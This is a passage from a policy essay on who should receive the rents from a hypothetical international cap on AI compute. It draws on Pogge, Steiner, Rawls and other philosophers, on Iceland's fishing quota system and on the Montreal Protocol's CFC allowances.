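Pogge wants to show that rich countries owe this money rather than give it out of generosity. He distinguishes a duty to help people in need from a stricter duty not to take part in injustice against them. If we discovered very poor people on Venus and ignored them, we would fail in the duty to help, but we would not be treating them unjustly, because we had nothing to do with their poverty. Pogge gives three reasons why the situation of the world's poor differs from this case, each from a different tradition in political philosophy.

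One is that rich countries shape the rules of the world economy and impose them on the poor, although other workable rules would leave far fewer people in severe poverty. For example, international rules let whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources and borrow in its name. Pogge thinks this helps explain why poor countries have so many oppressive governments and civil wars.

Another is exclusion from natural resources without compensation. Affluent people use far more of the planet's resources than others do. They often pay for what they use, but they pay other affluent people, so little of the money reaches the poor. The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that people may take land for themselves only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He thought this limit could be lifted if everyone ended up better off than anyone had been under it, and he believed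 English day labourers already lived better than kings in the Americas. Pogge doubts this was true even then and considers it plainly false of the poorest fifth of humanity today.

The last is history, because conquest, slavery and colonial rule helped determine who is born rich and who is born poor. Pogge argues that nobody should uphold extreme inequality that came about through enormous crimes. He does not rely on the claim that descendants of the perpetrators owe compensation to descendants of the victims. Some people reply that Africa would have been just as poor without colonialism. Pogge answers that different people would then have been born, so nobody can tell a starving person alive today that she would have been starving anyway.

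### Which grounds apply to a permit

The historical argument has little bearing on compute in particular, because AI companies bought their chips from willing sellers. Past crimes may well give rich countries a reason to transfer money to poor ones, but the money could come from an income tax just as well as from permit sales. Pogge himself says that the arguments from history and from shared institutions would support almost any reform that helped the poor. Only the argument from exclusion explains why users of a particular resource should pay.

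The argument from shared institutions fits a compute cap in one respect, arguably better than it fits world trade. Trade rules developed out of many separate decisions, whereas a cap would be a single agreement that a few powerful states negotiated and everyone else had to obey. Pogge also argues, against both Nozick and John Rawls, the American philosopher whose theory he was extending, that no economic arrangement is the natural one. Any set of rules disadvantages those who would do better under another, so free permits for incumbents are no more neutral than an auction. Under this argument, poor countries have a claim to a fair part in designing the cap and sharing its proceeds. But the cap does not cause their existing poverty, since someone who lives on $2 a day after it begins was probably just as poor the day before.

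The strongest argument for a worldwide claim to the rents is that a cap excludes people everywhere, which is true even though chips are not a natural resource. A cap would forbid a woman in Malawi who owns no chips from training a large model, and she would get no payment in return if incumbents received all the permits. Exclusion can also cause material losses. If the cap raised the price of an hour of compute from $2 to $5, a small firm in Nairobi that would pay at most $3 could no longer buy it, and the firm's customers would lose whatever it would have made for them.

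The danger from AI justifies limiting compute, but by Locke's test it doesn't justify giving the permits to incumbents. The cap allows the same amount of computing however governments allocate the permits, so the woman in Malawi gets the same protection. If they divided the 60 billion hours equally, each of the world's 8.3 billion people could use about 7.2 hours a year or sell them for $22. If incumbents got every permit instead, she would be $22 a year worse off.

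A better defense of free permits is that the countries where incumbents are based might refuse to join without them. The choice would then be between a cap with free permits and no cap, and the woman in Malawi may well be better off with the cap. This argument justifies at most as many free permits as those countries would really insist on before joining.

### Steiner, Beitz and Risse

Other philosophers who think the world has a common claim to resources would pay the money out differently. Steiner (2011), in *The Global Fund*, would finance his equal shares by taxing states on the full value of their territory, minus the value added by human effort. Under that rule, the fund would collect the whole $3 from each chip-hour. Steiner points out that a further tax on the use of resources would reduce the fund's revenue by the same amount. Likewise, if every government put its own $1 tax on a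 chip-hour, companies would pay only $2 for a permit, and national treasuries would get a third of the money.

*Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* points out that under an equal split, a country that takes only its per-person share pays no net rent. In the compute example, people who use less than about 7.2 hours of computing a year, including the computing behind services they buy, would gain on balance from the dividend. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues for giving each person an unconditional initial capital grant. If the fund divided each year's $180 billion among that year's roughly 130 million newborns, each would receive about $1,400.

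The American political theorist Charles Beitz would direct the money to societies. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he uses Rawls's thought experiment of the original position, in which people choose rules without knowing their place in the world. Beitz argues that representatives who did not know whether their country had oil would want insurance against having none. They would agree to redistribute resource wealth so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. A poor country's government might then spend the money on schools or courts without giving citizens any cash.

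Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, draws a weaker conclusion from common ownership. In *On Global Justice* (2012), he holds that humanity owns the earth in common, but that this entitles each person only to an equal opportunity to meet basic needs from its resources. Someone in Canada whose basic needs are secure would have no claim to a payment. His view also covers only what exists without human effort. It could guide how permit money is spent, but it does not show that permits belong to everyone.

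### Objections to global resource taxes

Rawls rejected any permanent sharing rule between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he accepted a duty to help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions, but the duty ends once those institutions are in place. He thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and noted that Japan had prospered with few resources. He imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second.

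Pogge had already answered an earlier version of Rawls's view. He agreed that corrupt rulers keep many countries poor, but he argued that foreign governments and companies help to corrupt them, and that poverty makes officials easier to bribe. He also questioned why being born on one side of the border between Mexico and the United States should affect a person's prospects so much, when being born in Kansas rather than Iowa makes little difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators see a tension here in Rawls's theory, because being born in a particular state is as much a matter of luck as being born into a particular class.

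Rawls's example of the two countries is persuasive when applied to chips. Americans who saved and built data centres should keep the return on them, which is part of the $2 cost of an hour. But nobody earned the additional $3 by saving. Rawls also wrote that any unjustified effects on distribution from organisations for cooperation between peoples would need correcting. A follower of Rawls could therefore oppose a tax on Saudi oil and still object to a compute cap that gave all the permits to American companies.

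The British political theorist David Miller objects that nobody can measure countries' resources on a neutral scale. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that the value of a resource depends partly on the rules and culture of the people who hold it. If a country bans building on its coast, the price of the land falls, but the country has just as much coast. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown thinks people who believe in equal claims should be ready to divide resources by their monetary value if nobody finds a better measure.

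Compute permits mostly avoid Miller's problem, because a permit that trades worldwide has one price. The problem would return if countries had separate caps and could not trade permits. A permit might then cost $3 in the United States and $6 in China, and the agreement would have to specify which price to use when calculating what each country owed. Miller also thinks nations gain a special claim to territory by living on it and shaping it over generations, but this argument does not apply to newly issued permits, because no nation has that kind of attachment to them.

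Hayward (2005), in *Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend*, warns that Pogge's charge could make poverty worse. Poor countries that mine or drill would have to pay it, while rich countries with few resources would feel it only indirectly. Pogge replies that higher prices pass much of the cost on to rich consumers, but poor consumers buy some of the same goods. Hayward would instead tax each country on the "ecological space" it uses per person, which covers pollution as well as materials.

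A charge on compute would be close to what Hayward wants, because it would fall on use. Most users are also in rich countries, although companies in poor countries would pay the same $5 an hour. Charging the countries that mine the minerals for chips, or the factories that make the chips, would be a mistake. Under the use cap, the scarcity rent is in the permit, and a charge earlier in the supply chain would raise the cost of chips.

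Casal (2011), in *Global Taxes on Natural Resources*, criticises both Pogge and Steiner. She proposes a "Global Share" that would tax either ownership or use, at rising rates where possible, and give priority to people who are worse off. Pogge aims to bring everyone up to a basic standard, whereas under Casal's proposal people above that standard could still receive something. Pogge (2011), in *Allowing the poor to share the earth*, replies that his dividend is a modest step that many people could accept, while Steiner presents his fund as a fully just system.

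Rising rates would be hard to apply to permits. If a company paid $3 each for its first billion permits and $6 each after that, it would have a strong reason to spread its computing across subsidiaries or buy computing services from smaller firms. Charging a uniform price and weighting payouts towards the poor would achieve much of what Casal wants with less evasion.

### Equal shares or need

An equal split of the $180 billion would give each person only 6 cents a day. Splitting it among just the people who live on less than $3 a day would give each of them ten times as much. The World Bank's *Poverty* estimates that there are 811 million such people in 2026, which is 9.8% of the world's population according to a September update from the World Bank (2026). A wider group would include the 3.7 billion people who lived on less than $8.30 a day in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Poverty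 & Inequality Update* (2025).

| Who is paid | Number of people | Each person's yearly payment if the rent is $180 billion | If the rent is $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | $22 | $7 |
| People on less than $8.30 a day | 3.7 billion | $49 | $16 |
| People on less than $3 a day | 811 million | $222 | $74 |

The last column uses the case where the marginal user would pay only $3 per hour of compute. The payments are in ordinary dollars, while the World Bank adjusts its poverty lines for local prices. A dollar buys roughly two or three times as much in most poor countries as in the United States, so $222 would be a larger part of a poor person's income than it appears.

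Nobody has a list of the 811 million people, however, and *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates the cost of helping them without one. It uses household surveys from 34 countries where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live. Statistical models set each household's payment by predicting how poor it is from characteristics officials can check, such as what its house is made of. Reducing extreme poverty in these countries from 13% to 1% of the population would cost $211 billion a year. If officials knew every household's situation, they could reduce the total shortfall below the poverty line by the same amount for a quarter of that. For the whole world, the estimate without this knowledge is $304 billion a year.

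The $180 billion would cover about 59% of that. These estimates use an older poverty line of $2.15 a day, and in the 34 countries the newer $3 line raises the cost by 64%. They also exclude administrative costs and assume that governments do not cut existing programmes in response. Targeting is still far cheaper, because paying everyone in those countries an income equal to the poverty line would cost about five times as much.

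The case for equal shares is that everyone is subject to the cap, so everyone has the same claim. Equal payments also require no judgement about who is poor, which leaves officials less room to reward their supporters. However, *Natural Resources* questions from an egalitarian standpoint whether justice requires equal shares of resource benefits. People's prospects also depend on many other things, such as schooling and health, and an equal share of resource benefits does little to offset disadvantages in these.

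Most of the money should probably go to the people who need it most. A payment of $22 makes almost no difference to someone in Norway, while $222 could pay for a poor family's school costs or a new roof. The argument from exclusion can show that the money belongs to the world's people without implying that everyone must receive the same amount. In some of the poorest countries, so many people are poor that universal payments cost little more than the best targeted ones. A fund could keep much of the simplicity of equal payments by paying everyone in those countries and targeting payments elsewhere.

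Mixed plans are also possible. Tax Justice Network's *Carbon tax for global justice* (2023) proposes equal cash dividends in every participating country alongside climate grants for poorer countries. If a compute fund split its money evenly between a universal dividend and payments to people in extreme poverty, everyone would receive about $11 a year and each of the poorest would receive another $111. The fund could also pay poorer governments' costs of complying with the cap, as the Multilateral Fund does for the treaty on refrigerants.

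The countries whose consent matters most would not all want the same rule. China would gain from an equal worldwide split, which would bring its citizens about $30 billion a year, compared with the $18 billion its government could tax at home. The United States would lose, because Americans would receive about $7 billion, compared with the $130 billion their government could tax. Paying only people in extreme poverty would bring almost nothing to either country. But if governments sent those people just a tenth of the rent, each would still receive about $22 a year, as much as from an equal split of the whole amount.

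## Fishing quotas in Iceland: the argument that rents belong to existing holders

In 1984 Iceland limited its cod catch to save the stock, and gave the fishing rights for free to people who already owned boats. Since 1988 Icelandic law has also declared the fish the common property of the nation. Icelanders have argued about this arrangement for four decades, and its defenders have developed an unusually thorough case for letting existing users keep a rent.

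### How Iceland divided the catch

*Initial Allocation of ITQs in the Icelandic Fisheries* (Runolfsson and Arnason) reports that fishing around Iceland was open to almost anyone until the mid-1970s, and that foreign fleets took nearly half of the cod and other fish that live near the seabed. Iceland then extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, and the foreign trawlers left, but the catch was still too high. From 1977 the government limited the number of days on which boats could fish for cod, but not their catch on those days, so owners bought more boats and raced each other to catch the fish. *Overfishing* (Gissurarson, 2000) reports that officials cut the fishing days of deep-sea trawlers from 323 in 1977 to 215 in 1981, while the fleet kept catching far more than marine biologists advised. Between 1945 and 1983 the capital invested in fishing grew by well over 1,200%, but the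 real value of the catch grew by only 300%.

In late 1983 biologists recommended cutting the cod catch by almost half. Parliament responded with a law that let the fisheries minister set a total catch for each species and give every boat a share. The law passed the upper house by one vote. *Allocation of Demersal Harvest Rights in Iceland* explains that a boat's share depended on its catches between 1 November 1980 and 31 October 1983. The shares went to the boat owners, and the crews got none.

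Parliament meant the quotas to last one year, but kept renewing them. The Fisheries Management Act of 1990 made them indefinite and freely tradable. Each quota is a percentage of the total catch, so its tonnage rises and falls with the yearly limit. A holder can sell the percentage or lease out one year's fish. The Social Democrats, who were in the coalition government, insisted on a clause saying that a quota is not permanent property and that the state owes its holder no compensation for taking it back.

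Boats under 10 tonnes were at first exempt from individual quotas. Runólfsson (2023), in *Evolution of User Rights Quality in the Icelandic Fisheries*, finds that their number rose from under 1,000 in the early 1980s to more than 2,000 by 1990, and their share of the cod catch rose from about 3% to nearly 15%. Most of the new boats were just under 10 tonnes. The exemption therefore shifted part of the rent from quota holders to anyone whose boat fit under the threshold. Exempting small users from a compute cap could have the same effect, because a company could split its computing among many small customers' accounts.

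### What the quotas became worth, and to whom

Gissurarson cites an estimate by the Icelandic economist Ragnar Arnason that the price of cod quota rose from $55–87 a tonne in 1984 to $1,050–1,389 in 1995. The total value of all quotas rose from $36–57 million to $235–275 million. Most fishing companies made heavy losses before the quotas, and most became profitable afterwards. Runólfsson thinks the first quotas were cheap partly because they lasted such a short time.

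Larger companies bought out smaller ones. The ten largest held 24.6% of the quotas for cod and similar fish in the 1991/92 season and 37.6% seven years later. One of them, Samherji, had owned little more than a single trawler in 1983, so a small company could still grow by buying quota. Runólfsson reports that in the late 1990s Iceland limited each company to 8% of all quotas by value, or 12% if none of its owners had more than a fifth of the shares. The limit is now 12% for every company.

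Gissurarson argues that this concentration is misleading because the ten largest companies had about 10,000 shareholders between them in 1998. But his own figures show that the ten biggest shareholders in each company owned 59% to 99% of it.

### The case for existing users

Hannes Gissurarson, an Icelandic political scientist who began arguing for private fishing rights in 1980, thinks people who call the quotas a gift misunderstand where the rent came from. He imagines sixteen boats fishing where eight would be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that each boat costs $1 million a year, including an ordinary return for its owner, and that together they catch $16 million worth of fish a year. No owner then earns more than that ordinary return. Eight boats could catch the same fish for $8 million, so the rent the sea could have produced is the other $8 million, which the sixteen boats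 waste each year on fuel, hulls and crews that add nothing to the catch.

Now the government gives each owner a tradable sixteenth of the catch. A sixteenth is $1 million worth of fish, which a fully used boat can catch at a cost of $500,000. An owner who wants to leave can therefore ask up to $500,000 a year for his share, although he earned nothing above his costs before. A buyer who pays less than that also gains. An auction would have shrunk the fleet just as well, but eight owners would have lost the bidding and been left with boats that nobody wanted.

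Gissurarson claims that giving quotas to existing owners was the only available Pareto improvement, meaning a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. He accepts that the first recipients enjoyed a windfall, but he thinks nobody else deserved it more. The recipients had invested in boats, gear and skills on the understanding that the sea would stay open, while people who had never fished lost little when it closed.

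The claim that nobody lost depends on whose losses are counted. British crews had fished these waters for generations, but by 1984 they had no access and received no quota. If past fishing creates a right to future fish, it is hard to see why it should do so only for Icelanders. Iceland argued at the time that it depended on fish more than any other country in the North Atlantic. This argument from need supports the Icelandic nation's claim at least as well as the boat owners'.

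A second argument is that secure rights give quota holders a reason to protect the stock. Someone who holds a percentage of all future catches gains when the stock grows, so he has a reason to accept low limits and report neighbours who cheat, whereas someone who rents a quota for two or three years would rather have a big catch now. Gissurarson compares the two to an owner and a tenant, and warns that charging for quotas would turn owners into tenants.

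Runólfsson tests this idea with Arnason's measure, which scores fishing rights from 0 to 1 on how secure, exclusive, lasting and tradable they are. Iceland's combined score rose from 0.12 in 1978 to 0.51 in 1984 and 0.85 in 2007, then fell to 0.76 in 2013, after the government raised fees and opened a summer fishery to small boats without quotas. Between 1984 and 2013, the score correlated with the value of the quotas at about 0.7.

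This is weak evidence that strong rights improve a fishery. Runólfsson assigned the scores himself, and two series that both rise over several decades will usually correlate. A fee also lowers the score by definition, and it lowers the price of a quota because the buyer will have to pay the fee. The score and the price would therefore fall together even if the fee had no effect on how anyone fished.

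The argument from consent is more practical. The association of vessel owners supported the quotas, and Gissurarson thinks Parliament could never have introduced an auction or a rent tax if the association had opposed it. New Zealand began with a rent tax on quota holders in 1986, but later replaced it with a charge that covered only the system's running costs, because the government wanted the companies' cooperation. The need for consent is a good reason to give existing users something, but it doesn't show that they owned the rent.

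### The buyers who came later

By March 2000, 80% of the quotas had changed hands, according to an article in the newspaper Morgunblaðið that Gissurarson cites. Taking back the rent would therefore have meant taking it largely from people who had paid for it.

The American economist Gordon Tullock had described this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). In one of his examples, a city limits the number of taxis, and the first licence holders make a large gain. They then sell their licences at a price that reflects all the extra income buyers expect. A driver who buys one earns an ordinary living after paying for it, but would lose his savings if the city lifted the limit. So everyone in the trade will fight to keep a privilege that no longer makes any of them rich. Tullock saw no good way out, and advised governments to avoid creating such privileges.

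Henry George argued that paying for a bad title to land doesn't make it a good one, and he would have said the same about quotas. Iceland's quota buyers also had a clearer warning than landowners, because the 1990 act created an indefinite right rather than a perpetual one. Runólfsson explains that the state must pay for a perpetual right if it takes it back, but may be able to revoke an indefinite right without compensation. A careful buyer should therefore have paid less for a quota than for a perpetual right.

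But in practice, the state and the banks treated quotas as property. The tax office taxed the sale of a permanent share as a sale of property. Families paid inheritance tax on quotas, and courts divided quotas in divorces. Banks' loan contracts barred borrowers from moving quota off a mortgaged boat without the bank's consent, and Iceland's Supreme Court accepted this in 1999. Each decision was sensible by itself, but together they made the warning in the 1990 act much harder to act on. The parties that governed from 2009 to 2013 abandoned the idea of using auctions to shorten the quotas' duration.

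A compute cap that called its permits "not property" but let companies hold them indefinitely would probably have the same result. A fixed end date would work better. In the compute example, a permanent right to one $3 chip-hour a year would sell for about $60 at a 5% return. A right that shrank by a tenth of its original size every year and ended after ten years would sell for only about $14. Governments could give incumbents this kind of right without creating Tullock's trap.

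### The case for fees

Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist at the University of Iceland, has argued since at least 1990 that fishing companies should pay for their quotas. In *From Natural Resources to Human Rights* (2018), he accepts that trading quotas is efficient but objects to giving them out free on the basis of a few years' catches. He shows that Iceland had plenty of advice to charge for fishing. In 1975, nine years before the quotas began, the economist Per Magnus Wijkman recommended a landing fee or an auction of fishing permits, and the government's three chief economic advisers from the late 1950s to 2002 all favoured fees.

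Arnason himself once agreed, saying in 1979 that the system should make it possible for nobody to become worse off, and that selling permits or taxing catches were the most promising ways to achieve this. By 1990, however, he was advising Parliament to keep the free quotas and remove the limits on their duration and sale. His earlier view is easy to defend, because a government that sold quotas could use the money to buy out the owners who had to leave and still have some left for everyone else. The mathematician Thorkell Helgason proposed almost exactly this in the same newspaper in 1979.

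Gylfason contrasts Iceland's fish with Norway's oil. Norway has collected about 80% of its oil rent for the public, whereas Iceland's fishing fees took only 10% of the fishing rent, according to a 2015 estimate. But Norway also gives away its fishing quotas. It most likely treats oil and fish differently because it decided who owned the oil before it had an oil industry, while its fishermen had been at work for centuries and many lived in northern districts that the government wanted to keep populated. Compute resembles fish in this respect, because AI companies are already using it.

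Weitzman and Gylfason, in *Icelandic Fisheries Management*, go further and argue that a fee should replace the quotas because it would be fairer and more efficient. Anyone could then catch as much as they liked if they paid the fee on each tonne. This part of the argument works badly for compute. A $3 fee would hold computing to 60 billion hours a year only if officials had guessed demand correctly, and a cap meant to prevent a disaster can't depend on that guess. Selling a fixed number of permits raises the same money without the risk of exceeding the cap.

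### The ruling of the UN Human Rights Committee

Two Icelandic fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, had a boat and a fishing permit but no quota, so they had to lease quota from its holders at high prices. They asked the authorities for a quota but did not get one. In 2001 they announced that they would fish without one to bring the matter before a judge. Icelandic courts convicted and fined them, and they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

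In October 2007 a majority of the committee found that Iceland had violated article 26 of the covenant, which forbids discrimination. The majority objected that Iceland had made the quotas permanent from 1990, turning a right to use public property into private property. Original holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas at market prices instead of returning them to the state for fair distribution to new holders. The majority accepted catch limits, and agreed that giving quotas to active fishermen might have been reasonable as a temporary measure in 1984. It asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system.

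Some dissenting members thought Iceland had reasonable and objective grounds for favouring people who had invested in fishing. Yuji Iwasawa and Ruth Wedgwood stressed that states need wide discretion when they regulate an industry.

Iceland's Supreme Court had taken a position close to that of the dissenters. Gylfason writes that the court condemned the system in 1998 and then suddenly saw no discrimination in 2000. But as Gissurarson explains, the 1998 case concerned fishing permits, which could not be transferred. In effect, they went only to owners of boats that had operated in the 1980s or of boats that had replaced them. The government then opened the permits to others. In 2000 the court upheld the quotas, partly because a newcomer could buy one. The UN majority thought that having to pay the original holders was part of the problem. A rule that lets newcomers buy in keeps an industry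 open, but it leaves the rent with the original holders.

According to Gylfason, the government changed the wording of its law but not the substance, and told the committee that a new constitution would deal with natural resources. It refused to compensate the two men, saying it would then have to compensate countless others. In 2012 the committee closed the case, citing partial compliance. That October, 83% of voters in a national referendum supported declaring natural resources that are not privately owned to be the nation's property, but Parliament had not adopted the new constitution when Gylfason wrote.

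The majority's distinction between temporary and permanent rights is useful for a compute cap because it would allow governments to give incumbents free permits in an emergency, but not to let them keep the permits permanently. The ruling would have little legal effect, since the committee can't enforce its views and neither the United States nor China has accepted its power to hear complaints from individuals.

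### The catch fee and the 2025 increase

Parliament passed a small catch fee in 2002 and began charging it in 2004. Since 2018 the fee has been a third of the profit that officials estimate companies make from catching each species. The estimate was open to dispute because many companies own both boats and processing plants. Such a company sells fish to itself, and reporting a lower price reduces the fee.

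In 2025 the fisheries minister, Hanna Katrín Friðriksson, proposed valuing the catch at market prices. Iceland Monitor's *Heated debate over proposed fishing fee hike went late into the night* (2025) reports that she called this a "correction" and that it could have doubled the charges. Under the new law, officials value cod and haddock at Icelandic fish market prices, and herring, mackerel and blue whiting at Norwegian prices, according to Baird Maritime's *Iceland enacts new fishing fees amid strong industry opposition*. The 2026 value for cod is 447.72 krónur per kilo, according to Ísland.is (2025), the Icelandic government's website.

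The opposition kept the debate going for 160 hours, the longest in Parliament's history, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*. The government used a rarely invoked rule to cut it short. The bill passed in July with no opposition votes, Iceland Monitor's *Fishing Fee Bill approved* (2025) reports, and took effect on 1 November. Such a fierce fight over a share of the profits, 41 years after the first quotas, fits Tullock's prediction well.

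The results so far are confusing. In October 2026 the chief executive of Brim, a large fishing company, said that fees had fallen since 2025 (Gunnarsson (2026), in *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*). He also said that nobody dared to invest because a complicated formula made the fees unpredictable. He has an obvious interest, but fees may have fallen, since they also depend on costs and the size of the catch.

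Brim's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was the second highest in its history. *Uppgjör Brims framar væntingum en horfur framundan sagðar „blendnar“* (Ægisson, 2026) attributes this to high prices, since the company caught less cod and similar fish. Prices for products made from such fish had risen by 21.6% in 2025, the most since 2008, according to *Telja ekkert annað í kortunum en að verð sjávarafurða hækki enn meira* (Ægisson, 2026). Analysts quoted there still warn that Icelandic fishing could fall behind if companies neglect investment. With prices this high, Brim's profit is weak evidence about whether the fee does any harm.

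The industry is reasonably concerned that if officials underestimate the cost of running a boat, the fee will take some of the money needed to replace it. A tax on compute rents under a stock cap would have the same weakness, because large technology companies supply chip time to themselves and can choose the price they report.

### What an AI company could claim

An AI company that borrowed the Icelandic argument would be claiming both the chips it has already paid for and the extra value that the cap creates. Its claim to the chips is stronger because, like the vessel owners, it invested before anyone limited its activity. In the compute example, chip owners lose $150 billion a year in the first years of the use cap, and $90 billion of that reappears in the price of permits. Gissurarson counts fishermen's knowledge as well as their boats, and an AI company could point to research teams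 that would have less to do.

But this claim lasts only until the surplus chips wear out. Permanent free permits would keep paying the owners $180 billion a year after they had nothing left to recover. The European carbon market provides evidence on how large a free allocation must be to offset a company's losses.

Existing holders' claim to the extra value depends on the argument that nobody is worse off, which fits Iceland's fish better than compute. Iceland's rent came mostly from ending waste. The country exports most of its fish and competes with other suppliers, so foreign customers didn't have to pay for the whole gain through higher prices. Under the compute cap, users pay for all of it. Those who remain pay $180 billion a year more than before, and those who drop out lose another $60 billion in benefits. A free allocation would protect the companies from loss, but not these users.

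Frontier AI, unlike an overfished sea, was also earning returns before any cap. Customers were paying rising prices to rent even old chips, although many AI companies were still spending more than they earned. These returns strengthen the first claim, because owners of profitable chips have more to lose than owners of boats in a failing fishery. They weaken the second, because the companies can't say that the cap restored a rent they had all been wasting.

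The money a cap would save AI companies is no reason to give them free permits, because they would keep that saving even if they had to buy the permits. A company might argue that its industry does waste money, since laboratories train bigger models partly to avoid falling behind each other. If they all cut back together, each could keep its place for less, like eight boats doing the work of sixteen. This is probably partly true. In the example, the industry would eventually save the $2 cost of each of the 40 billion hours that no longer run, or $80 billion a year.

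The argument about careful ownership is weaker. Fish multiply when left alone, so a quota holder's patience benefits everyone, but unused compute doesn't produce more compute. Permit holders would still have a reason to report illegal training, because it lowers the value of their permits, but so would companies that had bought their permits at auction. Permanent permits worth $3.6 trillion would also become worthless when governments lifted the cap, so their owners would have a strong reason to insist that AI was still too dangerous, even if it no longer was.

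Iceland's limits on quota ownership would also be a problem for incumbents if they were applied to AI. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so permits allocated in proportion to past use would give it about twice the maximum share that Iceland allows a fishing company to hold.

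## Refrigerant quotas: free permits for producers and later charges on the windfall

The quotas for CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, are the closest precedent for a compute cap, because they came from a treaty that limited a dangerous product made by only a few companies. The United States gave chemical companies these quotas for free and started taxing the gases six months later, whereas Iceland charged nothing for its fishing quotas for the first twenty years.

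### What the Montreal Protocol limited

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they break down and destroy ozone. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

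The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to apply the treaty at home, and its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) describes the terms. The treaty limited how much each country could produce and consume, without restricting particular uses, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. CFC production and consumption had to stay at 1986 levels from July 1989, then fall by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and they later brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

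Each chemical counted towards the limit according to how much ozone it destroys. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant in cars, had a weight of 1, and CFC-115 had a weight of 0.6, so a country that made six fewer tonnes of CFC-12 could make ten more tonnes of CFC-115. A compute cap would need similar weights, because a new chip does far more computing in an hour than an old one.

The treaty also required its members to stop importing the chemicals from countries that had not joined. By 1992 it had 81 members, which together consumed over 90% of the world's CFCs and halons.

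### Free allowances and the estimated windfall

In August 1988 the EPA divided the American limit among the companies that had produced or imported the chemicals in 1986, in proportion to their volumes that year. A company needed a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram it made. An importer needed only the consumption allowance, and a company that exported a kilogram could get its consumption allowance back. Companies could trade allowances, but they couldn't save them for the next year.

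According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), five domestic producers received 96% of the consumption allowances for CFCs, and Du Pont alone received 46%. The thousands of companies that used CFCs to make refrigerators or to clean circuit boards received none. The American system therefore resembled a cap on the output of chip factories, under which the rent goes to the chipmaker.

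The EPA knew that this would create a windfall. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 1987), it estimated that free allowances would transfer $2.0 billion to $5.7 billion to their holders from 1989 to 2000. These are present values in 1985 dollars, with income from later years discounted. If the money was divided in proportion to allowances, Du Pont would have received $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion of it.

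The estimate depended on how quickly users adopted alternatives. CFC prices would rise by $3.77 a kilogram by 1999 if users promptly adopted all the cheap alternatives, and by $5.48 if they delayed. Consumption allowances for CFCs totaled 304 million kilograms in the base year, and half of that would remain by 1999, so the windfall that year would be between about $570 million and $830 million. In the estimates for both the fastest and the slowest response, the transfer to producers was about three times the real cost of using less of the chemicals.

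The Federal Register also says the windfall might be smaller, because producers might ration supplies among their regular customers at modest prices rather than charge what the market would bear. Even then, the EPA expected transfers of nearly a billion dollars or more over ten years. By August 1988 its officials were citing a higher figure of $7.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Du Pont said it expected no windfall.

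### Why the EPA did not charge for the allowances

The EPA considered auctioning the allowances or charging a fee. With a fee alone, CFC use could exceed the treaty's limit if more companies than expected paid the fee and kept using CFCs. A fee on compute could fail to keep use under a cap for the same reason. But the EPA called a fee combined with quotas a strong alternative to an auction, since the quotas would guarantee that the limit was met and the fee would collect most of the windfall.

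Its practical worries about auctions were that prices would be uncertain, speculators would hoard allowances and big companies would outbid small ones. The FTC staff thought these worries were mostly misplaced. They argued that allowances end up with the companies that value them most however the government hands them out, and that speculators make prices steadier by buying low and selling high. They took market power more seriously, because so few companies held the allowances, and suggested that the EPA keep the right to reassign the allowances of any producer that hoarded them to push up prices.

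The EPA and Du Pont also disagreed about innovation. The agency feared that free allowances would give producers a reason to delay substitutes, because a good substitute would end the scarcity that made the allowances valuable. Du Pont said taking away the windfall would slow the development of substitutes. The FTC staff answered that a company invests in a new product if it expects the product to be profitable, and can borrow the money if necessary.

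An AI company might similarly ask for free permits to pay for safety research. The FTC's answer is weaker here, because much safety research earns nothing for the company that does it and banks would not lend against it. But a government that sold the permits could pay for the research directly and choose who did it.

The legal problem was probably decisive. In 1974 the Supreme Court had distinguished between a fee, which an agency may charge for a specific benefit to a specific company, and a tax, which only Congress may impose. Several lower courts had since held that a fee cannot exceed what the service costs the agency. Handing out allowances cost the EPA little, while the allowances were worth billions. The Justice Department thought the EPA had the authority to hold an auction anyway. In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*, a statement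 to the Senate from Congress's auditors, Hembra (1989) was less sure and expected either an auction or a fee to be challenged in court. If the EPA replaced its quotas with an auction and a court then struck the auction down, the United States might break the treaty. Hembra advised Congress to settle the matter by passing a law.

A law that creates a compute cap could avoid this problem by explicitly empowering the regulator to sell permits or charge for them. Otherwise the regulator may give them away because that is legally safest.

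The EPA also described a "zero revenue auction". It would have raised no money for the government and let permit holders keep the windfall, but its public price would have let everyone see how large the windfall was. Suppose a company made 10 million kilograms in 1986 and wants only 8 million at the market price of $2 per kilogram. It pays $16 million for those and gets back $20 million, the market value of its original share, so it gains $4 million. Companies that want more than their original share pay for the difference.

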